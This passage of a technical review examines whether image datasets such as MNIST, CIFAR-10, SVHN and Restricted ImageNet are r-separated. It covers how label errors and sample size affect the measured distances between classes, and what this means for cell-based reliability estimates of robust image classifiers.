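The control also shows that a cell will rarely contain both a new image and a labelled one. Under random labels, about nine tenths of the training images have a different label from any given test image, so the nearest of these is almost as close as the nearest training image overall. The average distance to the nearest differently labelled image was 0.904 for MNIST, 0.475 for CIFAR-10, 0.271 for SVHN and 0.483 for Restricted ImageNet. All four are larger than $2r$, the greatest side length that separation permits, and the CIFAR-10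 distance is more than four times the permitted cell radius.

An average new picture is thus too far from every labelled picture to share a cell with one. It falls in an empty cell, where the model of Zhao and colleagues takes the classifier's majority vote as the correct label. r-separation helps only in cells that contain a labelled picture, and few pictures the classifier receives in use would fall in those cells unless they were close copies of the training data.

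### The theorem and its classifier

To prove that r-separated data always allow a classifier that is astute with radius $r$, Yang and colleagues construct one. For each class $i$, let $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ be the set of all inputs that belong to it, and let

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big),$$

where the distance runs from $x$ to the nearest member of the class. The classifier picks the class with the smallest $f_i(x)$.

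Suppose that $x$ belongs to class $y$. Then $f_y(x) = 0$, because $x$ is itself a member. Every member of another class $j$ is at least $2r$ away, so $f_j(x) \geq 2$. Now let an attacker move $x$ to a point $x'$ at most $r$ away. By the triangle inequality, the distance to any set changes by no more than the distance moved, so each score changes by at most 1. Therefore

$$f_j(x') \;\geq\; f_j(x) - 1 \;\geq\; 1 \;\geq\; f_y(x'),$$

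and no other class can have a smaller score than $y$. With the CIFAR-10 figures, $r$ is 0.106. If an attacker changes a picture of a dog by 0.1, the score for "dog" rises to at most 0.94 and the score for "cat" stays at 1.06 or more.

The scores can change by at most $1/r$ per unit of distance, a property called local Lipschitzness. The group suspected that ordinary networks lack this property, so it measured how steeply the outputs of its networks change near the CIFAR-10 test images. The steepness was 426 for the ordinary network and 13 for the most robust one.

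The group trained some networks with access to the test images, an advantage it admitted was unfair, to show that limited capacity did not keep actual networks from achieving this result. These networks reached 99.99% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.98% on MNIST. Without that access, the most robust CIFAR-10 network was 43 percentage points less accurate under attack on test images than on training images. The group concluded that robust training generalises badly. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the best SVHN accuracy under attack from 58.1% to 63.2%.

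### From a sample to a distribution

The theorem concerns the support of a distribution, meaning every image that can occur, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that extending their conclusion to the distribution requires assuming that the collected images represent its support.

None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lies closer than 0.212 to a training image of another class. If the test images are independent draws, then with 95% confidence fewer than 3 in 10,000 further images from the same source would lie closer. This bound is below a pmi of $10^{-3}$ but 30 times a target of $10^{-5}$. It applies only to images collected the way CIFAR-10's were.

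In a public review of the paper by Yang and colleagues for NeurIPS 2020, one reviewer wrote that no real-world data have well-separated classes, because lighting and lenses vary and objects can be partly hidden, and called r-separation a strong assumption, "unlikely to hold in practice". The reviewer also objected that the theorem's classifier compares each input with the entire training set, which would have to be available whenever the classifier is in use. The reviewer raised the score after the group responded that it meant to offer theory, not a system to deploy. Yang and colleagues warn in the paper that curated benchmarks may create a false sense of security.

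Two other reviewers objected to the training experiments. One thought the attack in the main tests was too weak to show true robustness, but withdrew the objection after reading an appendix in which a stronger attack lowered the scores by a few percentage points. The other noticed that the smoothest of the small MNIST networks was less robust than several rougher ones. The meta-review accepting Yang and colleagues' paper called its contributions "novel and solid" and noted that the reviewers had criticised how it implemented smoothness.

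A finite sample in many dimensions can look separated even when the classes overlap completely. This may be the most serious difficulty, and none of the reviewers raised it. The artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues are an example. In a sample of 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, any two examples differ by less than 2.8 in a given weak feature with a probability of about 95%, but the probability that they do so in all 10,000 is below $10^{-200}$. There are only about a billion pairs, so the closest pair is almost certainly more than 2.8 apart, over 40 times the attack size of 0.06.

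The artificial sample would pass the separation test by a much wider margin than any of the four image datasets, even though no classifier is both accurate and robust on the distribution it comes from. A second sample, used as the test set, would pass just as easily. The measured distances alone are therefore not enough to decide between the two accounts of the tradeoff. The random-label control is better evidence, because shuffling the labels greatly reduced the smallest distances in the image datasets but would barely change the distances in the artificial sample.

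In some kinds of data, separation fails even in the sample. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) used an algorithm from Yang's group on thirteen datasets and found eight to be fully separated. It counted a dataset as separated if $r$ was at least 0.00001, which is a low threshold. The other five contained examples with very similar features but different labels, mostly because conversion had reduced the features to yes-or-no values. In the two worst cases, removing enough points to separate the classes left only 68% and 79% of the examples.

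### Distances within a class

Separation sets a minimum distance between classes, but it does not require the members of one class to be close to each other. Suppose red points lie at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a line and blue points lie at 0.25 and 0.75. The classes are 0.25 apart, so cells of radius 0.12 around red and blue points do not overlap. But if we remove the red point at 0.5 and predict its colour from its nearest neighbours, we get blue, because the points at 0.25 and 0.75 are both blue.

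Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, tested whether images behave like this. They call a distribution $R$-clustered if no two members of the same class are more than $2R$ apart, and aligned if it is also r-separated with $r > R$. In an aligned distribution, every example is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new image the label of the closest training image, then never makes a mistake. They measured the distances in five datasets and ran this classifier on the test images:

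| | Smallest distance between classes (train to train) | Largest distance within a class | Accuracy of the nearest-neighbour classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 1.0 | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.211 | 1.0 | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.067 | 1.0 | 4.5% |
| STL10 | 0.369 | 1.0 | 11.3% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.235 | 1.0 | 21.2% |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, and STL10 contains larger photographs in ten classes. (The main text of the paper prints the error rates in a column headed "accuracy". The accuracies themselves stand in an appendix.)

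The largest distance within a class is of limited use. Two images are 1.0 apart if one pixel is fully dark in one and fully bright in the other, which is bound to happen among thousands of photographs. No L-infinity distance can exceed 1.0 on this scale, so one such pair in a class makes alignment impossible, however far away the other classes are. MNIST is no more aligned than CIFAR-10, but a nearest-neighbour classifier labels almost four fifths of the MNIST digits correctly.

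The accuracies are stronger evidence because they depend on whether the nearest image belongs to the right class. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour classifier scores 18%, compared with 10% for guessing. Most test images are therefore closer to a training image from another class than to any from their own, although every pair of classes is at least 0.211 apart. This agrees with the random-label control, where the average distance hardly changed.

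The result rules out one alternative to trusting the classifier's vote in an empty cell, which is for the reliability assessor to give the cell the label of the nearest labelled picture. On CIFAR-10, that label would be wrong for about four test pictures in five. The L-infinity distance is partly responsible, since nearest-neighbour labelling with Euclidean distance is 35% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 97% accurate on MNIST. But switching to Euclidean distance would make the cells round balls, which cannot fill a space without gaps or overlaps.

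Park and colleagues' figures show that one simple classifier fails on pixel distances. This does not rule out a better classifier, and the theorem of Yang's group concerns a classifier that has access to every member of each class. The figures therefore do not establish Park and colleagues' conclusion that the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy is intrinsic to the input space.

Their measurements are a partial check on the earlier ones. The distances for MNIST and CIFAR-10 agree with the 2020 figures to within 0.001, but for Restricted ImageNet they found 0.235 where Yang's group had found 0.180. ImageNet photographs vary in size and need resizing first, which may explain the difference. Their L-infinity value of 0.067 for CIFAR-100 is doubtful. They report a smallest Euclidean distance of 0 between its classes, which means that two identical images have different labels. Those images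 are also 0 apart in L-infinity distance, so the 0.067 must either be an error or have been calculated without some of the images.

### How many examples the theorem needs

A robust classifier may exist even when it can't be learned from the examples available. Prach and Lampert (2024) prove this in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, using data that are far better separated than any photographs. For a learner that will receive 50,000 examples, their construction gives each example 22 features with a value of +1 or −1, and a hidden rule assigns a label to each of the $2^{22}$ (about 4.2 million) combinations. A 23rd feature is a tiny number whose sign always equals the label.

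Reading the last feature gives perfect accuracy, but an attacker can erase that feature with a tiny change. A robust classifier would have to know the hidden rule, and the learner has seen the labels of at most 1.2% of the combinations. Since the rule can be anything, the learner can only guess the rest. Averaged over all possible rules, no learning method reaches 51% accuracy under attack. The classes are still 2 apart, because examples with different labels must differ in at least one of the 22 large features.

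Prach and Lampert also prove that enough data always suffice if a robust classifier exists, and their proof in effect fills the cells of a grid. Suppose that the inputs lie in the unit cube and that some classifier is robust with L-infinity margin $\delta$. Differently labelled examples are then at least $2\delta$ apart, so $\delta$ has the same role as $r$. A nearest-neighbour classifier will reach 99% accuracy on average, against changes of up to $\delta/2$, if the number of training examples is at least

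$$37 \left\lceil \frac{1}{\delta} \right\rceil^{d}.$$

The brackets round $1/\delta$ up to a whole number, so the power is the number of cubes, with sides no longer than $\delta$, that fill the input space. Two examples in the same cube are at most $\delta$ apart and must share a label. The factor of 37 makes it unlikely that a new example lands in an empty cube. If $n$ random examples fall into $m$ cubes, that chance is at most $m/(en)$, where $e$ is about 2.718, or just under 1% when $n = 37m$.

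For MNIST, with $r = 0.369$, the formula requires three intervals per pixel and more than $10^{375}$ examples, but the dataset has 60,000. The bound covers the worst case, in which examples may appear anywhere in the cube. Handwritten digits occupy a small part of it, so a classifier can do well with far fewer examples. The bound is the number needed to guarantee, from separation alone, that nearly every cell that matters contains a labelled example.

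Network size can also be an obstacle. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that, even when data are well separated and a flat boundary can divide them, there are cases where the error under attack stays above a fixed level unless network size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Experiments on real images support the same conclusion, though the effect is milder. When Prach and Lampert enlarged the training sets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack rose reliably. They also found directions in the input space along which the images vary only slightly, but which are still enough for high accuracy when there is no attacker. These directions resemble the weak features in the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues. Prach and Lampert take human vision as proof that an accurate and robust classifier of photographs exists, but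 Tsipras's group sees no firm evidence that people are as accurate or as robust as researchers tend to assume.

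## SVHN and Restricted ImageNet: how wrong labels and sample size move the minimum

The permitted cell size on SVHN depends on one pair of images out of about 2.7 billion, because the separation distance is a minimum over all pairs. A single wrong label can therefore change this distance greatly. The distance also depends on the number of images, since more images make more pairs that could be close.

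### The images that Yang's group left out

One photograph appears twice in the SVHN training set, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5. The minimum distance between differently labelled training images is therefore 0, and no cell, however small, can separate the two copies. In the next closest pair, one image is labelled 5 and the other 1, and Yang and colleagues judged the 1 to be a clear labelling mistake. When they removed three of the 73,257 images, the minimum rose from 0 to 0.094, or 24 steps on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

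Restricted ImageNet had the same problem. Three photographs appear twice in its training set, once labeled as a cat and once as a dog. The group left these out along with two other images that it calls "highly noisy". Removing these images, at most eight out of 257,748, raised the minimum from 0 to 0.180.

Even after the removals, a single wrong label could sharply reduce SVHN's minimum. In the random-label control, the closest pair with different labels was only 0.012 apart, or 3 pixel steps, so SVHN contains near copies. If the control used the same images as the main measurement, the two pictures in that pair share a true label, since no differently labelled pair is closer than 0.094. If one of them had been mislabelled, the separation distance would have been 0.012, and cells could be only an eighth as wide.

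### Wrong labels that leave the minimum unchanged

ImageNet's makers found its photographs by searching for the class names on image search engines, as *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes. The same photograph can turn up under two names. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reviews an audit which indicates that the makers removed duplicates only within each class. This probably explains why Restricted ImageNet lists some photographs as both cat and dog.

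Audits have found many more wrong labels than these. *Pervasive Label Errors* examined ten datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not SVHN. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) cites an error rate of 6% for ImageNet's validation images, and a study of 13,450 of them, mostly of wild animals, that put the rate at 12% after ecologists found many classes ambiguous or overlapping. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) counted only images in which no annotator could see the labelled object, and found 150 in 10,000.

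Restricted ImageNet should have a lower rate of wrong labels, because it merges related classes. A photograph of one dog breed labelled as another is still correctly labelled "dog". But even a rate of 0.1% would mean about 258 wrong labels in the training set, and Yang's group left out at most eight images. Most wrong labels don't affect the minimum, because a wrong label lowers it only when the image is unusually close to one with a different label. The average photograph in Restricted ImageNet is 0.492 from its nearest differently labelled neighbour.

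A wrong label can also raise the minimum. Suppose a picture of a 1 and a picture of a 7 are 0.05 apart and an annotator labels the 7 as a 1. The two pictures now share a label, so the search skips the pair. Inspecting the closest pairs with different labels will therefore reveal mistakes that lowered the minimum but none that raised it, so correcting only those mistakes pushes the estimate upwards.

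Unusual cases often contain more errors than typical ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of pictures that models tend to get wrong, have wrong labels, compared with only about 4% in a sample from ImageNet-A, another benchmark of difficult photographs. The closest pairs in a dataset are also extreme cases, so wrong labels are probably common among them. Yang's group printed the images it removed but not the pairs that set the new minima of 0.094 and 0.180. If one of those pairs also contains a wrong label, the distance between the classes in that dataset is larger than the published figure.

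### When to remove an image

If a picture plainly shows a 5 but its label is 1, the mistake is not evidence of how close the two classes are. Correcting the label is better than deleting the picture, because the picture is still a valid example of what a camera will see.

Some pictures have no single correct label. A house number may be so blurred that half of all readers see a 1 and half a 7, and a photograph may contain both a cat and a dog. If the three duplicated photographs in Restricted ImageNet contain both animals, neither label is wrong. Deleting such pictures makes the data look separated, but similar pictures will still appear in use, and the classifier will probably do worse on them than on clear ones.

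An assessor can reduce the risk of hiding such cases by asking annotators to judge the pictures without knowing which ones are close together. The assessor should apply the same removal rule to every picture and publish the minimum before and after removal. This checking takes human labour, which the cell-based model was meant to save.

It takes less work to keep the ambiguous images and count them as errors. Zhao and colleagues already set the unastuteness of a cross-boundary cell to 1. If SVHN's images occur in use as often as they do in the dataset, three of them have a combined weight of 3/73,257, or about 0.00004. That is 4% of a pmi target of $10^{-3}$, but four times a target of $10^{-5}$. The assessor could then choose the cell size from the remaining images and report the exceptions as part of the pmi. The known exceptions also suggest that there are others nobody has photographed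 yet, which this calculation omits.

### More images can only lower the minimum

Adding an image to a collection adds pairs and removes none, so the smallest distance cannot rise. If the labels are correct, the minimum in any sample is therefore at least as large as the true minimum of the distribution. A sample average, by contrast, can be too high or too low.

Suppose one in every billion differently labelled pairs is closer than 0.1. A balanced collection of 10,000 images in ten classes has about 45 million differently labelled pairs. If we treat the pairs as independent, the chance of finding one closer than 0.1 is about 4%. With 50,000 images there are 1.125 billion pairs and the chance is about 68%. With 500,000 images we would expect more than a hundred pairs closer than 0.1. An assessor with only 10,000 images would almost certainly conclude that the classes are more than 0.1 apart.

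Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured these distances on 10,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table lists their results alongside those of Yang's group, ordered by number of pairs, and counts nine in ten pairs as differently labelled.

| | Images compared | Differently labelled pairs | Smallest distance |
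|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Risse and colleagues | 10,000 with each other | 45 million | 0.88 |
| MNIST, Yang and colleagues | 10,000 with 60,000 | 540 million | 0.812 |
| MNIST, Yang and colleagues | 60,000 with each other | 1.6 billion | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10, Risse and colleagues | 10,000 with each other | 45 million | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues | 10,000 with 50,000 | 450 million | 0.220 |
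| CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues | 50,000 with each other | 1.1 billion | 0.212 |

The smallest distance falls with each increase in sample size on both datasets. Between the first and last rows, it drops 16% on MNIST as the number of pairs grows 36-fold, and 21% on CIFAR-10 as the number grows 25-fold. An assessor who took the CIFAR-10 figure from the smaller collection would use cells up to 0.27 wide, and the closest pair in the full training set could then fall in the same cell.

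The comparison is not exact. The smaller collections may not be subsets of the larger ones, so chance could explain some of the difference. Risse and colleagues removed duplicates and corrupted images, which can raise a minimum, while Yang's group reports no removals from MNIST or CIFAR-10. Even so, the order is the one expected from the argument. In SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the test images are farther from the training images than the training images are from each other, but comparing test with training images involves fewer pairs. The greater distances are therefore weak evidence that new images will be far from other classes.

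On CIFAR-10, accuracy and robustness start to conflict once an attacker can change pixel values by half the distance between two images of different classes, because the attacker can then move both images to the midpoint. For a pair 0.27 apart, that takes a change of 0.135 to each image. Risse's group put the threshold too high, at about 0.25, because it considered the change needed to turn one image into another.

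### The same collections in three norms

Risse's group also measured each collection by L2 distance, which is the ordinary Euclidean distance, and by L1 distance, which is the sum of the differences at all pixel values. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and the traffic sign collection contains German signs in 43 classes. Each of the four collections has 10,000 images.

| | Numbers per image | Smallest L-infinity | Smallest L2 | Smallest L1 |
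|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.88 | 3.03 | 19.16 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 0.36 | 2.00 | 24.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.27 | 3.61 | 130.77 |
| German traffic signs | 3,072 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 31.46 |

The order of the datasets changes with the norm. MNIST has the widest gap in L-infinity distance and the narrowest in L1 distance, partly because a colour image has about four times as many pixel values as an MNIST image, so the L1 distance sums more differences. The differences between handwritten digits are also concentrated in a few pixels that change from nearly black to nearly white. An L1 distance of 19.16 is equivalent to about 19 pixels changing completely while the other 765 stay the same.

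Only the L-infinity column limits the width of a cubic cell, but the L1 and L2 columns are useful for finding near copies. Suppose a dataset contains two copies of a photograph with different labels, and one pixel value differs by 0.3 between them. The copies are 0.3 apart in both L-infinity and L1 distance. In L-infinity, that is farther than the closest CIFAR-10 pair, but in L1 it is tiny next to 130.77. A search in L1 or L2 distance would find this conflicting pair, but the usual L-infinity search would miss it.

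The traffic signs have the smallest distance between classes, at 0.07, or about 18 pixel steps. Their separation radius is therefore 0.035, barely above the attack radius of 0.031 commonly used on CIFAR-10. The distance was measured on only 10,000 images, after cleaning, and would probably be smaller with more images.

### A low quantile

An assessor could replace the minimum with a distance that only a small share of images fall below. On SVHN, a share of 1 in 10,000 is seven images, so the three bad ones could no longer determine the result.

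Some cells will then contain two classes. If the assessor counts every image below the quantile as an error, and 1 in 10,000 images falls below it, this adds 0.0001 to the pmi, a tenth of a $10^{-3}$ target. A target of $10^{-5}$ would need a share of perhaps one in a million, and none of the datasets in the tables above has a million images.

The quantile also depends on sample size, though less than the minimum does. It uses each image's distance to its nearest differently labelled neighbour, and adding images can only shrink that distance. A quantile over all pairs would settle at a fixed value as the collection grows, but it would be hard to turn into a pmi because every image belongs to thousands of pairs and one close pair is enough to cause a conflict.

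### Removing examples until the classes are separated

*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper from the group that measured the distances, describes adversarial pruning, a systematic way to remove conflicts. The user first chooses $r$. The method then links every pair of differently labelled examples that are at most $2r$ apart, and deletes the smallest set of examples whose removal leaves no links.

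Suppose a picture of a 5 is labelled 1 and lies close to five correctly labelled 5s. Deleting the mislabelled picture removes all five links. In an isolated pair, deleting either picture removes the link, so on SVHN pruning could delete the correctly labelled 5 and keep the 5 mislabelled as 1. Pruning would also keep one copy of the duplicated photograph, possibly the copy with the wrong label, whereas Yang's group dropped both.

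With two classes, a standard matching algorithm finds the smallest set to delete in time proportional to $m\sqrt{n}$, for $n$ examples and $m$ links. With three or more classes the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. A simple greedy method deletes at most twice as many examples as necessary.

The 2019 paper tested whether pruning makes simple classifiers more robust, using nine two-class datasets. An attacker had to move inputs between 1.2 and 4.7 times as far to fool a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the pruned data. For every dataset, $r$ was set to 0.3 because that value balanced robustness and accuracy, so pruning does not determine which radius an assessor should use. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) proves that nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers trained on pruned data approach the most astute classifier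 possible as the sample grows.

For reliability assessment, the number of deleted examples is more useful than the pruned dataset. The deleted images resemble inputs that will occur in use, so the assessor has to add their weight to the pmi. Losing 3 images in 70,000 therefore matters much less than losing 32% of the examples, as the tabular dataset did after separation.

### Counting conflicts at a given radius

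Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculated the lowest error any classifier could reach under attack. If two differently labelled images are at most $2\beta$ apart, where $\beta$ is the largest change an attacker can make, the attacker can turn both into the same picture. A classifier can give that picture only one label, so it gets at least one of the two wrong.

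With $k$ images from each of two classes, the method finds the largest number $M$ of such conflicting pairs in which no image appears twice. Each pair costs at least one mistake among the $2k$ images, so the error under attack is at least

$$\frac{M}{2k}.$$

For example, with 2,000 images per class and 40 conflicting pairs that share no images, every classifier makes at least 40 mistakes among 4,000 images, or 1%. The bound is exact for the sample, because some classifier achieves it. The name comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Here the penalty for moving one image onto another is 0 if they conflict and 1 if they do not.

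With two classes, $M$ is also the number of examples that adversarial pruning deletes at $r = \beta$, because the largest set of links with no shared ends is the same size as the smallest set of points that touches every link (König's theorem). The same calculation therefore gives an assessor both the images to inspect and the lowest possible error.

Counting conflicts avoids the main weakness of the minimum. In the uncleaned SVHN data, the minimum is 0, but at a radius just below 0.047 the conflicts involve at most three images and the lowest possible error is about 0.004%. The assessor could calculate the share of conflicts at many radii and choose the largest radius at which that share stays well below the pmi target.

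The count still depends on the sample. Bhagoji and colleagues used 2,000 images from each of two classes, which makes 4 million pairs, while the full CIFAR-10 training set would give 25 million for the same two classes. A larger sample can reveal new conflicts, so the bound from a small one can be too optimistic. Bhagoji and colleagues found their classes so far apart in L-infinity distance that the bounds were of little interest, so they concentrated on L2 distance. Yang and colleagues cite this work and a paper by Pydi and Jog as showing that the bound is zero at the usual attack sizes. That fits the measured distances, since two images more than $2\beta$ apart can't conflict.

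The original method handles two classes at a time. Later work, including *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025), extends it to more.

### A curve of the minimum against sample size

An assessor can also measure the smallest distance on random subsets of different sizes, such as 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000 images, and plot the results. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, this takes about 1.25 billion comparisons of 3,072 numbers each, and the smaller subsets can reuse those distances. Neither Yang's group nor Risse's published such a curve.

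If the curve levels off, this is some evidence of a real gap between the classes, but if it keeps falling, the last value holds only for that sample size. If the distance in the CIFAR-10 rows of the table above kept shrinking at the same proportional rate, ten times as many images would bring it from 0.212 to about 0.15, and the separation radius to about 0.075. This extrapolates from two measurements that differ in data cleaning, so the numbers could easily be wrong.

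A flat curve does not prove separation either, because a rare lookalike from another class would lower the curve only after being included in the sample.

### Redrawing the cells as data arrive

Zhao and colleagues would redraw the cells if new labelled data significantly changed the estimate of $r$, but they do not say how large a change is significant. New images can only lower the minimum, so each redrawing makes the cells smaller unless someone has corrected a label.

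When the separation distance for CIFAR-10 images falls from 0.27 to 0.212, each of the 3,072 pixel values needs five intervals instead of four. That multiplies the number of cells by $(5/4)^{3072}$, or about $10^{298}$. An assessor who tests balls around chosen pictures, as Dong and colleagues do, keeps the same number of balls but has to sample them all again, because almost none of the points drawn from the larger balls would fall inside the smaller ones. The assessor could instead shrink only the cells near the new conflict, but then the cells would no longer all have the same radius.

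Monitoring $r$ also requires labels. Unlabelled images, which a system collects without extra effort while it runs, are enough to estimate the operational profile but not the distance between classes. Wrong labels distort the estimate of $r$ more here than in a fixed dataset, because a camera in use often records the same object many times in a row. If an annotator mislabels one of two nearly identical frames, the estimate drops almost to zero. Someone therefore has to check the labels of every new closest pair before the cells are redrawn.

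## MNIST: a cell radius of 0.3

MNIST has the widest gap between classes of the four image collections that Yang and colleagues measured, so large cells should be safest there. Dong and colleagues used this gap in a reliability estimate. Their separation radius is 0.369, half the smallest distance between differently labelled training images (0.737). They chose a cell radius of 0.300, which leaves a margin of 0.069, or about 18 steps on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

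In the first version of the model, Zhao and colleagues used 0.1003 and 0.100, but those are distances between digits compressed to eight numbers each. Dong and colleagues use the compressed digits only to estimate the operational profile. They measure the radius in pixel values because robustness concerns changes to pixels.

### From a digit to its ball

A variational autoencoder is a network that learns to compress each picture of a digit to a summary of a few numbers and to rebuild the picture from it. Dong and colleagues fit a smooth density to the summaries and use its value at each summary as the weight of that picture. The autoencoder then rebuilds a "clean" picture from the summary. The tester takes a ball of radius 0.3 in pixel space around the clean picture and gives every point in it the label of the original picture.

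The tester then needs the unastuteness of each ball. Simple random sampling is impractical when this is very small, because measuring an error rate of one in a billion takes billions of samples. Dong and colleagues instead use adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. The sampler finds the 10% of points nearest to an error, draws new points that are at least that near, and repeats this until it reaches actual errors. Multiplying the fractions from each round gives the probability of an error, so an error rate of $10^{-18}$ takes about 18 rounds.

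Around one test digit, this method gave an unastuteness of $5.85 \times 10^{-19}$ for an ordinary network and $1.93 \times 10^{-22}$ for an adversarially trained one. A formal verification tool could not prove either network correct throughout the same ball. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that misleads a network. The smallest such changes it found were 0.315 for the ordinary network and 0.791 for the adversarially trained one, both outside the ball.

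### Results for two networks

Both classifiers are small networks with one hidden layer of 256 units.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0.0051 | 0.0173 |
| Test error | 0.0235 | 0.0212 |
| Average unastuteness of the balls | above the test error | below the test error |
| Estimated pmi with 70,000 balls | 0.000474 | 0.000177 |
| Average smallest misleading change (DeepFool) | 0.198 | 0.514 |

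Adversarial training cut the estimated pmi by a factor of 2.7. It lowered the test error by only 23 images in 10,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

Dong and colleagues plot the average unastuteness, the pmi and its upper bound at 97.5% confidence against $k$, the number of balls sampled. Of these values, they print only the pmi at $k = 70{,}000$. For the ordinary network, the average unastuteness settles above the test error as $k$ grows, and the pmi is much lower. The variance of the pmi oscillates, and Dong and colleagues describe the upper bound as relatively loose. They attribute all this to a few digits having much more weight than the rest, so that the estimate can jump whenever the sample includes another of them.

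The bound may even be too tight. Dong and colleagues compute the variance as

$$\frac{1}{k-1}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i \lambda_i^2}{\sum_i w_i} - \hat\lambda^2\right),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of ball $i$, $\lambda_i$ its unastuteness and $\hat\lambda$ the estimated pmi. Dividing by $k-1$ treats every ball as an equal piece of evidence. Suppose that 10 balls in a sample of 1,000 each weigh a thousand times as much as any other. These ten carry 91% of the total weight, and by the usual formula for an effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, the whole sample is worth only about 12 equally weighted balls.

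The two versions of the method also give different estimates. Zhao and colleagues assessed a network with the same training and test errors as the ordinary network in the table. They tested the 170,000 most probable cells of the compressed space and estimated an average unastuteness of 0.107 and a pmi of 0.0365, without an upper bound. That pmi is 77 times the later estimate.

### Why the pmi is so far below the test error

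The test error is 50 times the estimated pmi for the ordinary network and 120 times for the other. Every ball here takes its label from a real digit, so this gap can't be explained by the vote in empty cells, which could explain a similar gap in the two-dimensional examples.

Part of the gap probably comes from the training images. MNIST has 70,000 images, the same as the number of balls, and the networks were trained on 60,000 of them. Over all 70,000, the ordinary network mislabels 0.77% and the adversarially trained one 1.79%. Including the training images accounts for a factor of three in the ordinary network's gap and hardly any of the adversarially trained network's.

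The weights probably explain more. Dong and colleagues assume that the collected images represent actual use. If so, common kinds of digit already appear more often among the balls, and weighting each ball by its probability counts that probability twice. The weighted average then estimates

$$\frac{\sum_i Op_i^2\, \lambda_i}{\sum_i Op_i^2} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_i Op_i\, \lambda_i .$$

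Suppose there are only two cells, one that receives 90% of inputs and has an unastuteness of 0.001, and one that receives 10% and has an unastuteness of 0.1. The true pmi is 0.0109, but the doubly weighted average is 0.0022, about a fifth of that. A classifier is most likely to get unusual digits wrong, and this formula gives them almost no weight.

If the images do represent actual use, the plain average over the balls is the better estimate of the pmi. For the ordinary network, that average is higher than the test error of 0.0235.

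The reconstructed images may lower the figure further, because an autoencoder that keeps eight numbers per digit loses much of what makes a digit unusual. A badly written 4 can be reconstructed as a more typical 4, which is easier to classify.

### Why the distance between digits is so large

Nearly every pixel in an MNIST image is either black or white. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call the images "quasi-binary", and their chart of pixel values has one peak near 0 and another near 1. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, rounded every pixel value to 0 or 1 and found that networks still labelled the digits accurately. The pixel values of colour photographs do not fall into well-separated groups like this.

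If one image has ink at a pixel where another has none, the two are therefore almost 1 apart. The minimum is below 1 because pixels at the edge of a stroke are often grey. In the closest pair of different digits, the pixel that differs most does so by 188 of the 255 steps, or 0.737.

Two copies of the same digit can also be about 1 apart in L-infinity distance. If someone moves a 7 one pixel to the right, some white pixels land on black ones, although everyone would still read it as a 7. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 of its 784 pixels. L-infinity distance ignores how many pixels differ and where they are.

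The distance also depends on contrast. Suppose a scanner records white strokes at 0.5 instead of 1. The digits are just as easy to read, but every distance halves, so $r$ falls from 0.369 to 0.184 and a cell radius of 0.3 is no longer allowed.

Digits would be aligned, in Park and colleagues' sense, under a distance that put every 3 closer to all other 3s than to any other digit, and likewise for the other digits. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification problem, because a nearest-neighbour classifier using it would make no errors.

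The attack radius for MNIST also varies between papers. Yang's group compared its distances with a radius of 0.1, while Chen and colleagues attacked MNIST with changes of up to 0.3. The separation radius of 0.369 is only 1.2 times the larger value.

### What fits inside the ball

At radius 0.3, a white stroke can fade from 1 to 0.7 and a black background pixel can rise from 0 to 0.3. A perturbation within the ball can therefore fade the original digit and draw a second one faintly on top of it.

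| Radius | Faintest level of an old white stroke | Brightest level of a new stroke |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.369 | 0.631 | 0.369 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

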